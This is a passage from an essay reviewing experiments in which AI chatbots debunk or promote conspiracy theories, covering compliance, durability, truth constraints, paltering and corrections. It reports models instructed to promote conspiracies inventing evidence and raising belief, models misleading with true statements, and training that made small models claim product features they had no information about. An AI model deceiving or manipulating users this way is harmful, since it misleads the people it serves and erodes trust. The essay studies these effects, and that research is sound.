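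Another worry is that the sentence people rated often included evidence they had cited, such as a photograph. A lower rating might therefore mean that they found the evidence less convincing but believed the theory as strongly as before. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested this by having the model write the sentence without the participant's evidence. In another condition, people rated their belief before describing their evidence, in case describing it had already changed how sure they felt. The effect persisted in both conditions. Similarly, Rabb and colleagues found that ratings of the general survey statement, which participants had first rated at the outset, fell by 11.7 points.

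An ordinary control chat also can't rule out that people said what the researchers wanted to hear. To test this, Rabb and colleagues had some participants chat about working from home and then read a notice saying that an AI had classified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The notice made the researchers' opinion plain without arguing for it. The full dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the notice did, which implies that the notice itself lowered it by about 4.

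Rabb and colleagues conclude that compliance can't explain their results. That is probably right for most of the effect, but the test is imperfect because a blunt notice may irritate people, while a patient, detailed conversation may make them feel they owe a concession. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not noticeably alter the effect. This is further evidence against compliance, since one would expect the announcement to matter if people were mainly trying to please.

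The researchers add that people are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for two months. This is a fair point, though people who roughly remember their last answer may repeat it to be consistent. Behavior, such as which channels people keep watching, would be better evidence, but the experiments have so far relied on self-reports.

### What a lasting change can prove

Costello and colleagues also use durability as evidence of how people changed their minds. They rely on a well-known distinction between the central route to persuasion, where people think through the arguments and the change tends to last, and the peripheral route, where they respond to superficial cues or emotional appeals and the change tends to fade. Since belief stayed down for two months, the researchers suggest that participants "seriously considered and internalized" the model's messages.

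This would matter a great deal for the ethical question, because a change people reached through their own considered judgment is much easier to defend. But even if considered changes tend to last, a lasting change may not have been considered. Durability is evidence of careful thought only to the extent that unconsidered changes fade. People often believe conspiracy theories for years, for example, and hardly anyone would take this as proof that they had thought them through carefully.

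How long an effect lasts can also depend on memory. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, researchers warned people in advance about a misleading petition on climate science and repeated the warning to some of them 10 days later. According to the title, such reminders make the protection last longer, although a repeated warning need not involve any better reasoning than a single one.

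Deception is a more serious problem for the inference. Suppose the model had invented a document that refuted someone's theory. The person might read it carefully, draw the sensible conclusion, and give up the theory permanently, or at least until someone exposed the forgery. They would have taken the central route, which depends on how carefully the listener thinks, not on whether the speaker is honest. So even if two months of lower belief did prove careful thought, it wouldn't prove that the persuasion was honest.

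The experiments give some support to this worry. Ballot and colleagues got a larger change by lying about who was talking, although they measured it only immediately after the conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories, and that a later correction reversed the rise. A false belief may not fade without a correction.

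The effect's durability counts against some less flattering explanations of the 2024 result. If people had agreed only because they were tired or wanted the conversation to end, their ratings should have returned to their original levels within days. Instead, the new ratings lasted two months, even though participants had time to look things up or hear the other side from friends, and the researchers had told them after the experiment about the limitations of AI models. However, nobody recorded whether participants checked anything.

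A misleading argument can do more harm if its effect lasts. If it still shapes people's beliefs two months later, it may have led them to dismiss true information in the meantime, whereas an argument they forget by the evening does little harm.

A more direct test of considered judgment would be to weaken one of the reasons a participant was given. The participant whose belief in Jewish control of the media fell from 89 to 20 had heard that Meta has a board and institutional investors. Researchers could tell such a person that Zuckerberg still holds a majority of the votes, and ask for a new rating. If the argument about the board had persuaded them, their belief should rise a little, unless they had other good reasons for rejecting the theory. If it stayed at 20 and they could give no other reason, they had probably taken the model's word for it.

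## Is it the evidence that changes minds?

A dialogue with an AI model may weaken a person's belief in a conspiracy theory because they take the model's word or because they weigh its counterarguments. The fall in belief can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have changed features of the dialogues one at a time to see which changes make them less effective.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues distinguish four explanations for the drop in belief. One is that the content persuades people, because believers had never heard a good answer to their own reasons and the model supplied one. Another is the authority of the source, since people may regard a machine as neutral and well informed. The effect could also come from the conversation itself, which is patient and nonjudgmental and can continue until the person runs out of objections. Finally, the way the researchers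 measured belief might account for part of the effect.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they differ ethically. The dialogues could at least count as rational persuasion if their content changes people's minds. That is much harder to claim if people give in because of the AI's reputation or because it keeps arguing.

### Removing one feature at a time

The first of two experiments had 1,290 participants. Of these, 333 had the standard debunking dialogue with GPT-4, and groups of 127 to 164 each had one of seven variants. If the effect depends on a feature of the dialogue, removing that feature should shrink it.

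| Version of the dialogue | Fall in belief points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Participants know the model's goal | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Short replies | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Rated sentence omits the person's evidence | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
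| Belief rated before describing the evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| Model persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning did clearly worse than the standard one. The two changes to the measurement made no detectable difference, so the way the researchers asked about belief probably doesn't explain most of the fall.

The version that informed people is perhaps the most interesting ethically. Its instructions didn't mention persuasion, but told the model to "provide accurate information about the state of the evidence" and explain why the main claims were true or false. One worry about debunking dialogues is that researchers fix the conclusion in advance. These instructions left it open, at least formally, but they still called the belief a conspiracy theory, and most of the theories were false, so the model probably argued for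 much the same conclusions anyway. The difference would matter mainly for true theories such as MKULTRA, which a model describing the evidence should confirm. If informing people works about as well as trying to persuade them, there is little reason to tell the model to persuade.

In another version, participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. This version still worked, which matters for consent because it suggests that the method doesn't depend on hiding its purpose. But the same screen described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", an odd description of an AI that would argue for one side. This was also the only one of the six successful variants for which the data could not rule out a loss of more than half the effect.

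The debate version has a similar limitation. Participants read that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other, but the model had its standard instructions, so it was presumably as polite as usual. The result shows that people can be persuaded without expecting a friendly chat, but not what would happen if the AI were actually hostile.

Shortening the model's replies tested whether people give in because they are overwhelmed by the amount of text. The model wrote an average of 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and made about 18 factual claims instead of 26. If anything, the shorter replies reduced belief more, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

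Costello and colleagues acknowledge that, with groups of this size, each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Announcing the goal might have reduced the effect by a quarter, and the comparison would not have reliably detected it. On average, the six successful variants differed from the standard version by only 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 3.3. This is more reassuring, although opposite effects of individual changes could cancel out in the average.

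Removing features one at a time can also miss a feature that matters. Someone who takes two painkillers may feel no worse after skipping either one, but much worse after skipping both. Likewise, the model's warmth and neutrality might each make up for the loss of the other, and the experiment had no group in which both were removed.

### Persuasion without evidence

In the version without evidence, the model was told to persuade people while avoiding counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other appeal to reason. It still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of these conversations, it asked the participant in its first message to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks and the first responders.

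Belief fell by 3.8 points, about 7 points less than after the standard dialogue. Some of that fall was probably drift, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group, which chatted about an unrelated topic. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7 percent ended below it, compared with 16.5 percent after the standard dialogue.

This result counts against two rival explanations. Participants in both versions read the same description of the AI as neutral, and the AI told both groups that their theory was false. If people simply deferred to the AI, that should have been enough to change their minds. The two versions also scored about equally on building rapport, so a sympathetic manner wasn't enough either.

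But the instructions removed specific facts, citations, logical objections and alternative explanations together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of reasoning. The title *Just the Facts* is a little misleading about which of them matters. The instructions also made the model evasive. If someone lays out their evidence and the model tells them they are wrong, then changes the subject to a story, they may reasonably conclude that there is no answer. This evasiveness could account for some of the 7-point difference.

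It's also possible that GPT-4 was not very good at emotional persuasion. A preacher or a novelist might do far better with the same restrictions. So the comparison supports the claim that evidence and reasoning drove the effect of these dialogues, but not the broader claim that only evidence can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories.

### One message instead of a conversation

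The second experiment, with 903 participants, used the newer model GPT-5.2 and tested whether people need a conversation. Some participants had the standard three rounds, while others read a single message that answered the reasons they had written down, with no chance to reply.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Adjusting for the drop after the unrelated chat, the single message produced an estimated 79 percent of the full dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. Further exchanges may help, but one well-targeted message was enough to produce most of the change.

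Taking away participants' chance to reply made surprisingly little difference to the result, so the back-and-forth of a dialogue matters less than it seemed to. It is also hard to explain the effect by the model wearing people down, since it sent only one message. That message was still tailored to the participant's reasons, which made it a reply in a way that a standard leaflet is not. But the participant couldn't answer back, and being able to do so is part of what makes an argument feel like an exchange between equals.

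### What the model wrote and what people made of it

Costello and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the model's first message in each conversation for 16 strategies, such as citing credible sources, finding common ground and telling stories. They grouped the strategies into five families and compared the ratings with the changes in belief in four versions of the dialogue.

Messages that relied more on factual and logical rebuttal were associated with larger falls in belief, about 4.9 points for each standard deviation increase in such rebuttal. Citing sources and experts was associated with a further fall of 3.2 points. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no detectable relationship with belief change in this analysis.

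These are correlations, and the model's message depends partly on what the participant wrote first. A participant who cites a specific, checkable claim is easier to rebut with facts, and may also be easier to persuade, than one who reports a general feeling that officials lie. The experiment provides firmer evidence about rapport. When the researchers told the model either to inform people or to keep its replies short, it cut most of the friendly material and kept most of the rebuttal, and both versions worked as well as the standard one.

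The result about sources and experts doesn't fit neatly under either content or authority. When a team of engineers investigates a building's collapse and finds no explosives, that finding is evidence about the collapse, but anyone who accepts it is deferring to the engineers.

Another analysis counted individual claims, which GPT-4.1 extracted from the messages and Gemini 3 Flash sorted by type. In the standard dialogues with GPT-4, just under half of the claims were specific and checkable, such as the one about the rod in the moon-landing flag. Within each version of the dialogue, messages with more of these claims tended to score slightly lower on rebuttal (a correlation of −0.19) and much higher on citing sources (0.41). A message can apparently contain many facts without answering the person, which fits the success of the short replies.

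The newer model also used more reasoning in its arguments. In the standard dialogues, about 4 percent of GPT-4's claims were steps of reasoning, compared with 16 percent of GPT-5.2's. One such claim is that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. People can assess this largely by thinking about it, without having to trust the model, so the change is welcome if persuasion should offer reasons that people can judge for themselves.

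Participants in the first experiment also explained their reactions in their own words. The great majority of those whose belief had fallen mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People whose belief had not fallen complained of too little depth or evidence, and some thought the AI was biased.

These explanations shouldn't be given much weight. Few people would write that they changed their mind because the machine sounded clever, and the researchers directed participants towards the content by asking what they had found persuasive about "the AI's comments". The complaints are perhaps more informative, since they suggest that even the unpersuaded thought evidence ought to persuade them. But people also say "not enough evidence" when they don't want to change their minds.

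### Who is persuaded more

If evidence changes people's minds, those who are more willing to revise their beliefs should change more. Costello and colleagues tested this with 623 participants from the first 2024 study who had completed a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, with questions such as whether what you believe matters more than the evidence against it. The debunking effect was about 12 points among fairly closed-minded people (one standard deviation below the average) and nearly 20 among fairly open-minded ones.

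This pattern is expected, but the participants answered the questionnaire about 12 days after the dialogue, and people who had just changed their minds may have been more willing to describe themselves as open-minded. The statistical evidence is also mixed. The confidence interval excludes zero, but a Bayesian test hardly favours an effect over no effect.

Trust in AI has a clearer relationship with the effect. Across the second experiment and both 2024 studies, with 2,594 people in total, the effect was 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust and 17.4 points among people with fairly high trust. The gap is large, but trust isn't necessary for the effect.

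That gap isn't necessarily irrational. If a stranger tells you that a rod held out the flag on the Moon, how much your belief should change depends on how reliable you think the stranger is. When people can't check a fact themselves, the strength of the evidence depends partly on its source, so a person who ignored the source altogether would be reasoning badly. Content and authority are therefore only partly competing explanations of why people change their minds.

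People who trust AI may also differ from those who don't in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed people's trust directly in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with ChatGPT. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

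The strongest warning reduced the change in people's views by 28 percent, with an interval from 16 to 40 percent. People who read it also wrote and argued more. This could be partisan stubbornness, but a sensible person would respond in roughly the same way to a source that might be biased, pushing back harder while still giving some weight to a good argument. The beliefs were about economics rather than conspiracy theories, so the size of the effect may be different for conspiracy beliefs.

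### Human experts and rude machines

If people are deferring to a machine in particular, the effect should shrink when they think they are talking to a person. Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they would talk to an AI and others that they would talk to an expert, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone.

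Neither the label nor the tone made a detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points. Participants who had named no conspiracy theory discussed another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim, and their belief fell by only 5 points. The conspiracy theories were, a little surprisingly, easier to shift, perhaps because they more often rest on particular pieces of evidence that someone can answer.

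The label "expert" implied a human without saying so. Of the participants who were told their partner was an expert, 45 percent later wrote about the partner as a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. A bigger problem is that an expert is also an authority. Comparing two sources that people respect can show that the effect doesn't depend on the source being a machine, but testing whether respect for the source matters would require a less flattering label, such as "another participant".

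In Ballot and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, the dialogue worked nearly twice as well when people thought they were talking to a human rather than an AI. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and less of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. In a statistical analysis, perceived neutrality accounted for about 3.9 points of the 5.9-point difference between the two groups. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and those who had come to agree may have been more inclined to call their partner neutral.

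The model had the same instructions under both labels, so better arguments are unlikely to explain the gap. Unless the gap is an artefact of excluding people who saw through the deception, it shows that much the same content can persuade very differently depending on who seems to be offering it. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of AI since the earlier study, especially when their health is involved. Neither experiment supports the idea that awe of a machine changed people's minds.

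The chatbot's tone seems to have a limited effect on how well it persuades. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, told The Wall Street Journal about unpublished tests of affirming, neutral and condescending versions. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. The condescending one was somewhat less effective, but only when people knew it was an AI. When it was presented as an "expert", it was just as persuasive, though people were less interested in talking to it.

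Rand gave no figures, so it's hard to know how far to trust these results. If they hold up, flattery is unlikely to explain the effect. The friendly remarks that Dollman found so grating could probably be cut without weakening the effect.

### Questions without facts, and facts without a debate

Some people would prefer a chatbot that doesn't argue. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. Street epistemology is a way of talking to people about how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that process is, without debating whether the belief is true. The chatbot asked participants why they believed a conspiracy theory and then what doubts they had about it, and supplied no facts.

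Belief fell after the chat, but it also fell when people just wrote down their reasons or their doubts. The differences between the groups were not significant, so there is no sign that the chatbot added anything. Some of the fall may have happened anyway, because the study included only people who rated the theory above the midpoint and had no group that did nothing.

For comparison, another group wrote down their doubts about claims about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their belief in those claims fell about as much as other people's belief in conspiracy theories. Dwelling on doubts seems to weaken beliefs whether or not they are false.

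Meyer and colleagues argue that their approach has an ethical advantage because it respects people's autonomy and avoids manipulation. It is certainly gentler than a debunking dialogue. But if it weakens true and false beliefs alike, it doesn't favor true ones, and whoever chooses which beliefs to question largely determines what people end up believing. A debunking dialogue brings in outside evidence, and at least in principle the available evidence depends on what is true.

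Reflection is also a poor explanation of why the debunking dialogues reduce belief. Everyone in the experiments by Costello and colleagues described the evidence for their belief, including the control group, whose belief hardly changed. Belief fell no further when people described their evidence between the two belief ratings instead of before both.

The opposite test is to supply facts without a persuasive dialogue. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues gave 871 conservative Republicans a long online course in the last four days before the 2024 presidential election. The control group took a placebo course on the three branches of government. The others took about 24 short lessons on elections, which debunked false claims from both parties. Everyone could ask an AI assistant questions,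 but nobody had a conversation with a model that was trying to change their mind.

Participants earned money for correct answers in quizzes on the material, and the researchers told them that their opinions would not affect their pay. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence in American elections rose by 9.6 points relative to the control group, and by 14.7 among people who had started below the midpoint. Higher test scores were associated with larger gains in confidence in the group that studied elections, but not in the control group. This is what one would expect if learning the facts caused the change, although people who are readier to change their minds may also study harder.

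After two weeks, the effect had fallen to 3.6 points. By then Donald Trump had won, which may have raised confidence in the control group too. The researchers also assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view.

These results complicate the case for tailoring replies to each believer's reasons. In the experiments on the Trump shooting and Kirk's killing, a list of 15 checked facts barely changed anyone's beliefs, while a dialogue changed them much more. The election course was no more tailored than the list, but it was far longer, and participants were paid to be attentive. A course that covers nearly every popular claim about election fraud will include most of what any one believer has in mind. A tailored reply can address those claims in a few minutes, and people have more reason to read it because it responds to what they said.

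### Evidence that people can't check

There is fairly strong experimental evidence that the content of these dialogues changes minds, but the experiments tested content presented as evidence. Costello and colleagues varied whether the model offered evidence, but not the quality of that evidence. Models that are free to invent facts can also persuade people, so people who are persuaded by what looks like evidence aren't always responding to the truth.

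A message full of names, dates and measurements might persuade a reader in two ways. The reader may see how the details bear on the theory, or may just think that anyone who writes like this must know the subject. In the second case the reader is deferring to an authority created by the message itself. An experiment that changed the source's label from "AI" to "expert" would not reveal this, and one that removed the evidence would remove both effects, so it could not tell them apart.

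Rand's example in The Wall Street Journal contains material for both. Some people believe that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. The reply is that steel doesn't have to melt for a building to fall. It loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit (about 600°C), and the fires burned at such temperatures for an hour or more. Anyone can see that a beam might bend and fail without melting, which is enough to show that "it must have been explosives" doesn't follow from "the steel couldn't melt". A reader who grasps that has reasoned well, whatever they think of the AI. But they have to take the temperatures on trust, as with the rod in the moon-landing flag.

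Costello and colleagues quote a claim from the dialogues that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which investigated the World Trade Center collapse, found that the steel reached up to 1,000°C. The institute's figure of about 1,000°C was for the air on the burning floors. The mistake does little harm to the argument, since steel weakens well below that temperature. But hardly any participant could have noticed it, and it would have looked to them just like the correct claims.

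## Can the same method spread false beliefs?

If hardly anyone can spot a wrong temperature in a message about the World Trade Center, a model could perhaps write an equally detailed message arguing that explosives brought the towers down. Whether people would believe it matters for safety. It also matters for the ethics of debunking, because one of the better arguments for the legitimacy of these dialogues is that they rely on evidence, and good evidence is easier to find for true conclusions than false ones.

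### Argument as an asymmetric weapon

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", meaning one that works better for people who are in the right. Violence is symmetric, because a punch hurts just as much whoever throws it. Alexander thinks that emotional rhetoric and gripping documentaries are symmetric too. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. If the health agency wins, it does so "by coincidence", because it happened to hire better film-makers.

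A method that worked better for true conclusions than for false ones would be easier to defend, partly because being persuaded by it would be some evidence that the conclusion is true. Suppose such a method persuades 60 percent of listeners when the conclusion is true and 20 percent when it is false. A listener who thought the conclusion equally likely to be true or false, and was then persuaded, can be 75 percent confident in it (60 out of 80). If the method persuaded 60 percent of listeners either way, that listener's confidence should stay at 50 percent.

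Debunkers who use only a method that favours the truth also take a risk, because they will tend to fail when they are wrong. The outcome therefore depends on the evidence as well as on what they want people to think.

Alexander claims this asymmetry only for ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and admits that these may never occur. The essay also lists minimum standards for a productive debate. Both people should choose to take part, stick to the subject, accept that they might be wrong, and have a smartphone nearby to check simple facts. A debunking dialogue is polite and sticks to the subject, but the model's instructions fix its conclusion, and few participants are likely to look much up in eight minutes. It isn't obvious that argument still favours the truth when the listener can't check the facts.

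### Arguing for the theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,996 American adults, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 belief points. They then randomly assigned each person to a debunking dialogue or a "bunking" dialogue, in which the model was told to argue for the theory.

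The researchers chose undecided people because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways besides what they believe. If a model had lowered belief among believers more than it raised belief among sceptics, those other differences might have been the cause, rather than any advantage of arguing for the truth.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.7 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference between the sizes of these effects was small enough to be due to chance. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory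 findings of metals in the air, and the participant's belief rose from 49 to 99. By the end, the participant wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change".

The second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by about 12 points after a dialogue promoting it and fell by about 13 after one debunking it. OpenAI's safeguards had almost no effect on whether the model would promote conspiracy theories or on how well it persuaded people. In both experiments, promoting dialogues also raised belief in theories that had not been discussed, and debunking dialogues lowered it.

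If these averages are a fair guide, an undecided person who is persuaded by such a model learns very little about whether the theory is true. But some participants chose theories that are still open questions, such as the laboratory origin of COVID-19, so the comparison isn't strictly between truth and falsehood. A dialogue promoting a well-supported theory may have moved people in the right direction.

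In the first two experiments, the debunking model was also allowed to make things up, though it seems to have relied on this less than the promoting model did. In the first experiment, an automated fact-checker gave low accuracy scores to 11.8 percent of the claims the debunking model made for its side, compared with 26.5 percent for the promoting model.

### Requiring the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. They added a truth constraint, which told it to aim for both accuracy and persuasion, using only accurate claims. Under this constraint, among the 818 participants, promoting dialogues raised belief by 4.6 points and debunking dialogues lowered it by 11.0.

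This looks like the asymmetry Alexander describes, but much of it came from the model's behaviour rather than the listeners' judgment. In about 15 percent of the promoting dialogues, the model didn't really argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model had often begun presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in conversations of this kind, which pulled down the average for the whole group.

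When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64 percent of the standard model's effect, a rise in belief of roughly 7 or 8 points. The researchers compared these conversations with debunking dialogues in which the model would also have agreed to argue for the theory, and found that the promoting effect was 3.1 points smaller, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.1. This is weak evidence that listeners themselves favoured the true side, especially since the researchers hadn't registered the analysis in advance.

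Requiring the AI to stick to true claims did not detectably weaken the debunking dialogues. This removes the most obvious excuse for lying in a good cause, which is that lies work better. Inventing evidence to debunk a conspiracy theory carries a serious moral risk and seems to bring no benefit.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four models that were among the most capable available at the time. The researchers left the companies' safeguards in place and again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the models to promote a theory. A claim counts as false if the automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100.

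| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the models promoted conspiracy theories effectively. When instructed to debunk them, the same models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. But GPT-5.2, when instructed to promote a theory, argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 percent.

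So a very capable model can resist an instruction to mislead people, but we can't assume that it will. Anthropic asks Claude to be truthful and non-manipulative in the model's constitution, parts of which appear in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, because people need to be able to trust what AI models tell them. Claude Opus 4.6 nevertheless promoted the theory in nearly every conversation, and about two in five of its supporting claims were false. A company's stated standard of honesty is a poor guide to what its model will do when instructed to mislead people.

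### Misleading people with true statements

Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini, yet it raised conspiracy belief the most. This result and the truth-constrained dialogues both suggest that a model can promote a conspiracy theory without relying mainly on falsehoods. However, the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove anything about the effect of lying.

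One explanation is paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. It differs from lying, which requires a false statement, and from concealment by omission, which requires only silence. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The present tense made the sentence true, because the relationship had ended months earlier, but many viewers wrongly concluded that there had never been one.

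In negotiation experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that people who palter, or mislead others with true statements, tend to think it more ethical than lying because what they said was true. The people they misled, once they find out, judge paltering about as harshly as lying. One co-author is Francesca Gino, whose data in other papers has been questioned. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the source of the paltering paper's data, three of the co-authors report that Gino helped collect data for only one of the pilot studies.

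A model could easily palter, or mislead with true statements, about the moon landings. It could say that the United States was desperate to beat the Soviet Union, and that NASA later erased its original recordings of the Apollo 11 broadcast. These facts sound suspicious only if the model leaves out that broadcasters' copies survive, along with hundreds of kilograms of moon rock. A speaker with enough facts to choose from might substantially change even a careful listener's beliefs.

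Costello, Pelrine and colleagues think their truth-constrained model did something like this. In the first three experiments, most of the promoting models' claims were accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of the promoting dialogues, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively.

These figures are suggestive, but they don't establish how much paltering there was. Each group had only about 100 conversations, and accuracy wasn't assigned at random. A model arguing for a partly true theory has more true statements to draw on, so a few of the most accurate conversations may have been good arguments. Still, that is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since many of the theories were about subjects like the September 11 attacks. Debunkers can palter too, as the reply about Meta's board of directors showed, and political persuaders have at least as much reason to.

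True but misleading claims can also cause widespread harm. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effects of more than 13,000 Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), unflagged posts that encouraged doubt about the vaccines had 46 times the total effect of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. One of the most viewed was a true newspaper story about a doctor who died shortly after a vaccination. The false posts were more persuasive to people who saw them, but far fewer people saw them.

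The newspaper may not have meant to mislead anyone, so this isn't necessarily paltering. But the story could lead readers to badly misjudge how dangerous the vaccine was, even though a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct.

A model can also mislead without being instructed to. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied two small language models acting as shopping assistants, before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users immediately. When one of the models had no information about whether a product had the feature a user wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9 percent of cases before the training and 84.5 percent after.

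The training also made paltering more common and nearly doubled the harm each instance did to the quality of users' purchases. The models seemed to retain their information about the products but report it less reliably. The models were old and small, and paltering increased much less in two other tests, one of them about politics. But people generally like to hear that they are right, and a company that trains its model to please them may also be training it to palter.

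### Where the truth did better

In the first experiment, debunking and promoting dialogues changed belief by similar amounts on average, but debunking produced more large changes. Belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16 percent of participants after debunking, compared with 8 percent after promotion, where smaller changes were more common. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the promoting model persuaded many people that there might be some truth in the theory, while the debunking model led fewer people to give it up almost entirely. They noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, but debunking again produced a larger share of big changes in the fourth experiment.

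Such a difference may arise because one good refutation can discredit a theory, whereas a few suspicious facts rarely establish one. That would make false theories easier to debunk, but it could also make it easier to talk people out of true ones. For example, someone arguing that MKULTRA never happened would only need to convince people that one vital document was forged.

Corrections provide better evidence that truth has an advantage. After each dialogue promoting a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that the model had probably made false claims, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o went through the conversation and rebutted them. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points after the correction, to 5.8 points below its level before the original dialogue.

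The test conditions favored the correction, which came within minutes, with an admission of deceit, from a model that had read the whole exchange. People misled by a chatbot at home are unlikely to get such a correction. The correction was also a second persuasive conversation, so it may have worked simply because it came last.

The fourth experiment helps to answer that objection. Participants in the debunking group also had a corrective conversation, which examined what the model had told them. These conversations undid the effect of promoting conspiracy theories, but the fall in belief from debunking persisted. This would be stronger evidence if the corrector, GPT-4o, had been neutral. It may have tended to argue against conspiracy theories in general, in which case it would have looked for errors mainly in the arguments for them.

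People may also learn to resist a deceptive speaker if they have an independent way to judge its claims. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid 888 people to answer two-choice quiz questions. Some worked alone, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money by persuading them. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The rules forbade web searches.

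People working alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. With Claude, they got 82.4 percent right when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. The drop was larger than the gain, but scores had more room to fall than to rise because people already got most questions right. Claude roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when it was truthful and roughly halved them when it was deceptive, so there was little sign that truthful arguments were more persuasive than deceptive ones on a single question.

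Over the ten questions, however, people became less willing to follow Claude to a wrong answer, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but not significantly less willing to follow it to a right one. The drop was steep after questions where Claude had argued for the wrong answer and they had stayed confident of the right one. Liu and colleagues infer that people discounted Claude's arguments once they had noticed it was unreliable. This is much harder for a participant in a promoting dialogue, who has only one conversation, often about a subject they know too little about to notice the model's errors.

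The last apparent advantage of debunking over promotion is that it had a much larger effect on what people would tell others. In the fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the dialogue, and say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and increased the share who would publish one against it by 22.2 points. When promoting a theory, Claude and Grok each increased the share who would publish a supporting post by just under 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemini made no detectable difference.

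The researchers interpret this as a truth advantage in what people share. If it carried over to real posts, false beliefs planted by models would spread more slowly than corrections. But participants only imagined posting, and people may avoid endorsing a conspiracy theory because it is embarrassing, whether or not it is true. Someone who correctly suspected in 1960 that the CIA was running MKULTRA would have had the same reason to keep quiet. The asymmetry was just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved towards the model's side, which fits a reputational explanation at least as well as one based on truth.

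### What listeners can detect

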